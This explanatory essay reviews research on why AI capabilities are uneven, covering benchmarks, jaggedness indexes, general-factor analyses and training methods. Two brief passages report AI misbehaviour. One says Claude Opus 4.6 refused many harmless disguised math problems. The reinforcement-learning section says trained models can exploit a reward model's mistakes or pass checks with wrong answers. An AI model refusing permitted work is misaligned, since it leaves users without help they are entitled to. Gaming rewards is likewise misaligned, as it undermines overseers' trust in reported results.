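To get closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave models its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather the background information themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. This is the share of requirements an agent met, not the share of its work that was ready to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI later tested six models, including those two, and none met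 the standard it expects of employees. These are the newest models with results on whole jobs, so current models still have this weakness.

### Taste and judgment

In some recent cases, models make few factual errors but still produce work a good professional would not hand in. Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, on difficult biology problems. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet Anthropic's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

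In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a similar split in GPT-6.2 Astra, writing that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, backed by mostly negative reactions from other users. A benchmark for this weakness would be hard to build, because stating clearly what the user wanted would remove the difficulty.

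In the most detailed example from his review of Fable 5.2, Mollick asked the model to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The course had 6,000 pages of reading and a final exam that students called "impossible and inhumane". Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on the list and annotated the poems with Auden's own published remarks. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months. He checked the result himself and with other AI models, and found no major errors.

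But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish game in which the visitor had to ring bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

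This is what Mollick means when he writes that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. He isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste, its abilities or his own instructions. For the bell-ringing game, his instructions may be at fault, since "beautiful" can mean many things. But they don't explain the first version, because he had asked from the start for a fun course that did not punish the student.

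## How is unevenness measured, and how uneven are the models?

AI models are very uneven compared with people, although nobody has yet measured this across a broad set of tasks. They look much more even when compared with one another, since a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on most others.

### An experiment with consultants

Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who introduced the "jagged frontier", measured unevenness by its effect on the work of 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. They first tested everyone without AI, then randomly gave each consultant no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short lesson in writing prompts. Because the assignment was random, the groups' results probably didn't differ just because some kinds of people like using AI more than others.

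The researchers gave consultants two kinds of assignment. In one, they thought up a new product and planned its launch, which involved analysis and persuasive writing. In the other, they had to solve a brand strategy problem by combining figures from a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. The final version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, and the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results.

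On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders rated the quality of their work about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

On the brand problem, 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the lesson. Using GPT-4 without the lesson roughly doubled the error rate. GPT-4 had handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to follow its analysis to the wrong conclusion. The lesson may have made them trust the model more, but the accuracy figures alone can't show that.

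A current model might well catch what GPT-4, released in 2023, missed. The more lasting result is that experienced professionals, working on problems much like their daily ones, could not tell which assignment they would do worse with GPT-4's help. The experiment is a limited measure of unevenness because two assignments can show that a model helps with one task and hurts with another, but not how large or common such differences are. The results also depend on how people used GPT-4, since a more suspicious consultant could have ignored its advice.

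### Distance from the human average

Tests differ in difficulty, so a score of 41% could be excellent on one and poor on another. To measure unevenness directly, Morris and colleagues therefore express each of a model's scores in human standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores differ from one another. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

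For each task, the calculation is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. If z is above a limit C, such as 3, it counts as C, and if it is below −C, it counts as −C. Without this clipping, one task at which computers are millions of times faster than people would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across N tasks:

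J = √( [(z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²] / N )

Here m is the average of the z values. A model has J = 0 if it is two standard deviations better than people at everything, or two standard deviations worse at everything.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, the AIME mathematics exam, which has 15 questions, and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
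|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z for mathematics | – | – | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z for puzzles | – | – | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | – | – | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro, it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and its performance is more even because it improved more at the puzzles.

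People are uneven too, which helps in judging these numbers. If human scores on the two tests followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 15 would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, but only about one in 380 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. On this rough calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was extremely uneven by human standards, and Gemini 3 Pro was much less unusual.

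But Morris and colleagues stress that two tasks can only illustrate the method. The same model could have a completely different index if an analog clock test replaced the puzzles. The human groups also differ, since the AIME figures come from students good enough to sit a selective exam, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle figures are for people in general. Compared with average adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indexes to about 2.0 and 1.3.

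Another problem is that, for very strong models, the index partly reflects the tests' different ceilings. A perfect AIME score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, but a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 above it. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore still have an index of 0.47.

Measuring unevenness also requires choosing a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues discuss three options. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can be short and stable, but it may leave out skills that people don't have, and a high score may not carry over to practical work. A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier for users to understand, but one European catalog of such skills has about 14,000 entries. A list of the tasks people actually give to AI would most closely reflect AI's effects on the economy, but it would change constantly.

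### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on ten mental abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points. A total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult on all ten, which is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

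| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. The models scored have since had several successors, so these results don't describe current AI.

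The profile shows weaknesses better than strengths. A model can score at most ten points however far it exceeds an educated adult, so GPT-5 gets the same score for mathematics as a person who did well at school. The jaggedness index would capture more of that difference. Assessors also have to judge the definition's tasks by hand, without a fixed set of questions, so two of them might give the same model different scores.

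The equal weights are controversial. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories gets 9 points for the first, as if speed could compensate for being unable to learn anything lasting. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the scores, using a family of averages:

AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

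Each s is one ability's score as a fraction of its maximum. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lowering p gives more weight to the weakest abilities. At p = 0.5, GPT-5's total falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for both models because both score zero on memory. The proposed overall score is the area under the curve of this average over a range of p.

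This penalizes unevenness, but the right penalty depends on the purpose. For example, a translator can translate books well without being able to hear. For a job that needs every ability at once, the lowest score matters most, and the ordinary average doesn't show it. The ten separate scores are more informative than any of these totals.

### Benchmark scores rise and fall together

Despite the differences in these profiles, benchmarks mostly favor the same models. Epoch AI compared model rankings across about fifteen benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a ranking of models by coding skill predicts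 their ranking in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would.

Progress over time explains part of this. METR's time horizons, one of the measures in the comparison, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those models in much the same order. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover such a wide range of release dates. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, so the correlation for any one pair is uncertain.

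Principal component analysis shows how many separate dimensions a table of scores has. It first finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the first component explains nearly all the variation, one number per model gives almost as much information as the whole table.

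In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The second accounts for much less and is only borderline significant. It is high for models that are good at using computers and carrying out office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 had the lowest value. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

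Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much stronger first component, which accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with scores on all five well-known benchmarks in the analysis. The corresponding component in people, which psychologists call "g" or general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores on mental tests. The two AI analyses differ partly because Krakauer's five benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, while Epoch AI's collection also includes video and computer use.

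Krakauer then removed the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark tended to be unusually good on the others, so steady progress over time doesn't fully explain the general factor.

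Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have specialized. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for the four models released after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. With only four models and four tests, unrelated scores would give a first component of around 60% by chance, so we can conclude almost nothing from the 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

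His evidence for specialization beneath the general factor is a little better. After subtracting the first component, he found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. An average of about −0.25 is expected even without specialization, because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must sum to about zero. The stronger evidence is the pattern of correlations. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic problems with short programming exercises (0.53), while arithmetic and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Among models at the same overall level, some seem to be better at hard reasoning and others at routine steps.

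Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce the same correlations. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A better test would use an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores for that skill also followed the general factor, the deep view would look stronger, but outsiders can't easily identify such a skill because they don't know what the training data contains.

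### Why both findings can be true

Here are three invented models and an invented human average. The human standard deviation is 20 points on every test:

| | Mathematics | Science exam | Clock reading | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Model B | 70% | 75% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 55% | 1.8 |
| Human average | 40% | 50% | 85% | – |

Each test's score rises by the same amount from model A to B as from B to C, so every correlation between tests is exactly 1. One component accounts for all the variation, which means the general factor is as strong as it can be by the methods of Epoch AI and Krakauer. Yet all three models score well above people in mathematics and far below them at reading clocks. Model C scores highest on every test but is also the most uneven, because scores rose twice as much in mathematics as in clock reading from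 A to C.

The correlations don't use the last row. If people read clocks correctly only 45% of the time, the correlations would stay the same, but all three models would be much less uneven. A correlation shows whether a better model is better across tasks, so it doesn't detect weaknesses that all the models share, and those weaknesses are what make the models look strange to people.

Unevenness makes it hard to put people and models on one scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability. It estimates which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models that took several of them, so a model can earn a high score by doing well on hard tests without taking the easy ones. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human results to make the scores easier to interpret.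 But most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and struggle with ARC-AGI. A single scale has to rank one test as harder than the other, and either ranking is wrong for the people or for those models.

A version of the index from August 2026 has four scales instead of one. It gives every model and every group of people four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and predicts their scores roughly like this:

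expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, g is the score from pure guessing, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The weights a₁ to a₄ measure how much the benchmark depends on each ability. A puzzle test can now have a large weight on one ability and a science exam on another, so neither has to be harder for every model.

By this measure, the best models of that summer outperformed every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They roughly matched skilled generalists at long practical tasks and fell between average people and experts at abstract puzzles. The fourth ability covers old question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent models, so the human lead there is little evidence that people still do better.

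This is probably the clearest picture so far of how models' strengths differ from people's, but it is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the calculation gives a single set of abilities only with added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs put the best models below the average person at puzzles. The newest models have since scored above 90% on both of the ARC-AGI tests that help define that ability, so they may now rank higher. The science result may also overstate the models' ability. Skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA's hardest questions, worse than guessing among four answers, so a high score on these tests takes a breadth of knowledge that hardly any person has.

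### When an average misleads

Unevenness matters to someone deciding whether to use a model because a published average may not resemble the results on their own work. The economist Joshua Gans has built two mathematical models of this problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) starts with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A person willing to accept an average of at most 6 meters should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-meter average makes it look safe.

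In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at scattered points. It has to guess in between:

1. For a task at x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a). This is zero at either end and largest in the middle.
2. Averaged over a gap of length X, the error is X / 6.
3. If the known points are scattered at random with λ of them per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. A randomly chosen task, however, falls in a gap that is 2/λ long on average, because long gaps take up more of the line.
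4. The average error a user meets is therefore (1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap suggests.

Suppose λ = 2 and a user can tolerate an average error of 0.1. The user will meet an average error of about 0.17 and would be better off without the AI, even though an estimate based on the average gap, about 0.08, makes it seem good enough. A user who could see where the known points are would do better still by using the AI near them and working alone in the gaps. The consultants on the brand problem could not see where those points were, and in Gans's model, learning this from experience is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

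If new knowledge is spread as unevenly as the old, adding known points shrinks every gap but doesn't make the gaps more equal. With twice as many supports, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 meters, and people still spend 80% of the crossing on the 4-meter spans. Developers could reduce the unevenness by looking for the gaps and filling them.

The doubling in step 4 also depends on how a benchmark's questions are chosen. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions that are easy to collect and grade, and there is likely to be plenty of training data for those. The questions are rarely a random sample of the work people really do. In a random sample, long gaps would get their full share of the questions, and the published average would be right.

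Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, drops the line and the gaps and simply compares two mixtures of tasks. Suppose a model gets 5% of one type of task wrong and 40% of another. A benchmark with equal numbers of each reports an error rate of 22.5%. A firm whose work is 20% the first type and 80% the second meets an error rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%. A firm with the opposite mixture meets only 12%. In general,

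firm's error − benchmark's error = (w₁ − b₁)e₁ + (w₂ − b₂)e₂ + …

where e is the error rate on each type of task, w is its share of the firm's work and b is its share of the benchmark. The firm does worse than the benchmark suggests when the tasks it uses more heavily are, on balance, the ones the model handles badly. An even model would have the same e everywhere, and the difference would always be zero.

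The same arithmetic affects which improvements are worth making. Halving the 40% error rate would lower the overall error rate by 16 percentage points for the first firm, 10 on the benchmark and 4 for the second firm. The benchmark score would therefore understate the value of the improvement to the first firm and overstate it to the second.

Gans recommends that AI companies publish results by type of task, so that each organization can weight the results itself. OpenAI's research agents, for example, are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models, and a single average would hide that. But categories help only if they separate what a model does well from what it does badly, and a "consulting" category would have grouped both assignments in the 2023 experiment together.

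## How does training strengthen some skills more than others?

Models tend to be best at tasks that are common in their training data, that a program can check, and that developers have chosen to train them on. Each of these causes explains only part of the unevenness.

### Common and rare text

Learning to predict text makes a model better at producing likely text than unlikely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 even on tasks with only one right answer, where the likelihood of the text shouldn't matter. The models did worse at rare tasks than at equally hard common ones, and worse when the right answer was an unlikely string of words.

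One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. On the web, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

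| GPT-4's accuracy | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding the cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |

Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

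The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the cipher, and the second is how likely the answer is as text. For an exact decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so the second factor is irrelevant. A model that decodes imprecisely gives near misses some weight. Suppose a wrong sentence fits a tenth as well as the right one. If both are equally likely as text, the right sentence ends up ten times as probable as the wrong one. But if the wrong sentence is an ordinary one and a thousand times as likely as text, it ends up a hundred times as probable as the right one.

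Training models to reason weakened the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model could form acronyms from the second letters of words as accurately as from the first letters, though it needed far more reasoning. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

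Some newer models cope with much stranger text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as by spelling every word backward or alternating the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo each disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well as on the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems, so its results don't show whether it could have solved them. Among models with public weights, the average accuracy loss reached 54%. The disguises made the questions improbable, but the answers were still ordinary whole numbers, so this only partly retests the effect McCoy and colleagues found.

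### The kiwi problem

*GSM-Symbolic*, a better-known paper from Apple (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), attributed mistakes in arithmetic to the training data. The researchers turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a second test, they added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

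Irrelevant details lowered every model's score, by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the problems in the training data contained only necessary information, so the models had learned to use every number in a calculation. They concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

Later work has weakened both parts of the evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the new names and numbers, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for some of the remaining differences. Testing many models did not make up for having only 100 original questions, because if those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would look as if it had memorized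 them.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 paper, retested how irrelevant details affect models' scores. Apple had not released its questions containing such details, so the retest used new ones, with details written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 details as truly irrelevant. For example, it excluded a detail about an item being on sale for €12 last month, which might affect the price, but kept one about a worker taking three unpaid days off in February, when the question was about a later total. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by no more than two points for any model, even GPT-4o from 2024.

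That suggests the models were often responding sensibly to unclear questions. But a language model did the sorting, and it may have removed the details that confuse language models. A second model sorting the same questions kept 36% instead of 12%, although the drop disappeared with its selection too. The kiwi problem also isn't very ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Having people sort the questions would be a better test.

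The weakness also lasted longer in Bangla, which has much less text on the web than English. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when a problem included two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points. These drops are consistent with the amount of training text mattering, but neither result establishes that it does without a comparison on the same questions in English.

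### How a small model learned the 15 puzzle

Outsiders can rarely check what data a commercial model was trained on. Bhatia (2026) avoids this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small language model from scratch on only the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

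1. Bhatia created a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one that means "solved".
2. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Each solution became a "sentence", with 16 symbols for the starting board followed by the number of each tile the program moved.
3. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences, just as larger models learn to predict text.
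4. To play, the model receives a new board and repeatedly adds the symbol it considers most probable.

The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the same moves as the program it had learned from. It could not have memorized the solutions, because the puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements and a million is about 0.00001% of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few pointless moves and then tried to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output "solved". The model had assigned a probability of over 97% to its first wrong moves.

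This happened because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would include one only about 28% of the time. The model had seen a million examples of the move that finishes the puzzle, because every solution in the training data ends with one, but always after a long series of other moves and never directly after the starting board. It had learned to continue long solutions, which didn't prepare it for a puzzle that needs only a few moves.

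A child who could solve hard boards could solve that one too, because people usually learn the easy cases first. The experiment shows that training data alone can produce extreme unevenness, without rewards or commercial decisions. It doesn't show how much of a large model's unevenness comes from its training data. Adding some nearly finished boards to the training data would probably fix Bhatia's model. Large models have seen far more varied data and can check their work in writing.

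The amount of data also can't explain why models have improved so much at mathematics. People write far more about cars and errands than about competition mathematics, but recent models have been better at the mathematics than at questions like whether to drive to a car wash.

### Why checkable tasks have an advantage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps explain the gains in mathematics. It strengthens whatever led a model to answers that pass an automatic check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such checks: algebra software and Lean for mathematics, tests for code, databases for facts, and wins or losses for games. The alternative is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An automatic check has no learned preferences to exploit, though a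 model may still find a wrong answer that passes.

No program can check whether an essay is good. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimized without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor writing, often called "AI slop".

Even when a check is possible, someone has to build it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training agents to use computers, requires every practice task to satisfy two conditions:

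R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The checking program, R, must fail on E₀, the computer's state at the start, and pass on E*, an example of the finished state. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the task is to turn on dark mode, a program that passes when any setting has changed would meet both conditions but also reward changing the wrong setting. A separate stage therefore tests and repairs the checks. Mathematics problems with known answers need much less of this work, which is another reason to expect faster progress in mathematics.

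### Does the training carry over?

If practice in mathematics improved everything else equally, rewards would not cause much unevenness. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. In one version it imitated a larger model's worked solutions, and in the other it received a reward for each correct answer:

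| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

Training by imitation damaged skills such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a test of reasoning about plans from 10.7% to 65.4%, although all the practice had been in mathematics. Some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since the original model had little training in answering questions. Most of the improvement on "other tasks" came from one test, on which the score rose from 10% to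 28%, and instruction following hardly changed.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the practice questions from that of the reward. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, and varied whether the prompts were mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests, and whether the reward came from an automatic check or a reward model:

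| Practice and reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's reply to a reference reply. Training on chat improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat. The skills that are hard to check therefore depended more on the right kind of training.

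The first half of that result may not be due to checking, because a reward model that never saw the correct answers raised the mathematics score just as much. But most of the gain in mathematics appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which suggests that the training brought out an ability the model already had. Leading models train for much longer, which gives them more time to learn to exploit a flawed reward model. On the hardest mathematics in the study, the automatic check kept a small lead, 14.3% against 11.7%.

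The conversation results also need some caution because the judge was another language model, which may have shared some of the reward model's preferences. Getting high ratings from such a judge is very different from choosing a good research project, and the experiment gives no direct evidence that chat training would improve that kind of judgment.

### Rewarding work without a right answer

Developers have tried to make judgment tasks easier to check by dividing "good" into specific criteria. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model writes a checklist for each request, and another scores replies against it. The checklist for a short apology to a customer, for example, might include naming the mistake, offering a remedy and staying under 100 words. Training on these scores substantially improved a small model's ability to follow instructions. The model's score on one mathematics test also rose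 by 2.0 to 2.6 points, though the training included no mathematics.

However, ordinary rules could have scored the instruction-following test. The checklists usefully replaced an automatic check without much loss, but they did not have to capture anything like taste. An apology can meet all three criteria and still sound insincere. *Aligning Autoresearch* tackles this harder problem by trying to learn a reward that recognizes expert writing, without paying experts to label examples.

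A model that grades judgment tasks needs good judgment itself. In Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals, the best model agreed with experts on 60% of pairs. If its choices were used as the reward, four of every ten comparisons would push training in the wrong direction. Random errors would average out over enough comparisons, because correct choices would still outnumber wrong ones by 60 to 40. But if the grader consistently preferred a certain kind of bad proposal, more training would produce more of those. The models in that test were consistently biased toward proposals that answered the stated question most directly.

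Strong models have also been bad at some tasks that are easy to check, such as reading clocks and playing chess, so a lack of clear rewards can't explain every weakness. A program can draw a million clocks and label each with the correct time, and a chess game has a definite result.

### What developers choose to practice

Chess is an example of a skill that depends on a developer's choices. Karpathy attributes GPT-4's improvement at chess over GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's decision to add a large amount of chess data to its training. If he is right, people who took the improvement as a sign of greater general intelligence were partly seeing the effect of that decision. The chess ratings described earlier, in which a 2023 model far outplayed GPT-5.5, support this kind of explanation. Records of chess games were at least as easy to find in 2026 as in 2023, so a lack of available data can't explain GPT-5.5's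 weaker play.

Coding gets much more investment than chess because programmers will pay for good tools and AI companies can use the same tools to build their next models. Code is also easy to check, which gives training a clear reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' coding skill comes from that reward and how much from commercial interest. Claude's unusual mix of strengths, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", is some evidence that a company's priorities affect a model's skills regardless of how easy those skills are to check.

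Commercial interest doesn't explain every gap, though. Companies would presumably earn a great deal from a model with excellent business judgment, but they haven't yet built one.

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, published in November, Lee (2026) explains this unevenness through the "sim-to-real gap," which occurs when a robot learns something in a simulation that doesn't work in the real world. The company Figure taught a robot to walk by giving it years of simulated practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. Walking is easier to simulate than hammering a nail because the floor, as one robotics executive told Lee's colleague, "doesn't do anything," while a hammering simulation has to get the forces between hand and hammer right.

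Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking. Python follows the same rules in a practice environment as in a company's software, and a proof that Lean accepts is likely to convince mathematicians too. Most office work is more like hammering because it involves other people, who are almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption many people expect in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

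This fits what happened in the shop Claude ran for Anthropic. Simulated customers can ask for refunds, but they are unlikely to forge documents from a board of directors, as the newspaper reporters did. It fits less well with the experiments by Huan and Yin and their colleagues, in which practice helped with quite different tasks, so a practice environment can be useful without copying a job exactly.

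Lee may also make programming sound too easy to simulate. Python's rules determine what a program does, but not whether a company needs that program. OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks that involved writing code to serve its models. If the gap varies within programming, it probably varies within law or sales too, and AI may improve at some parts of those jobs much sooner than at others.

### Training as a limited budget

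Shu and Wei (2026) try to turn such observations into a mathematical theory in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. They treat training as a limited supply of changes to a model's weights, which different abilities compete for.
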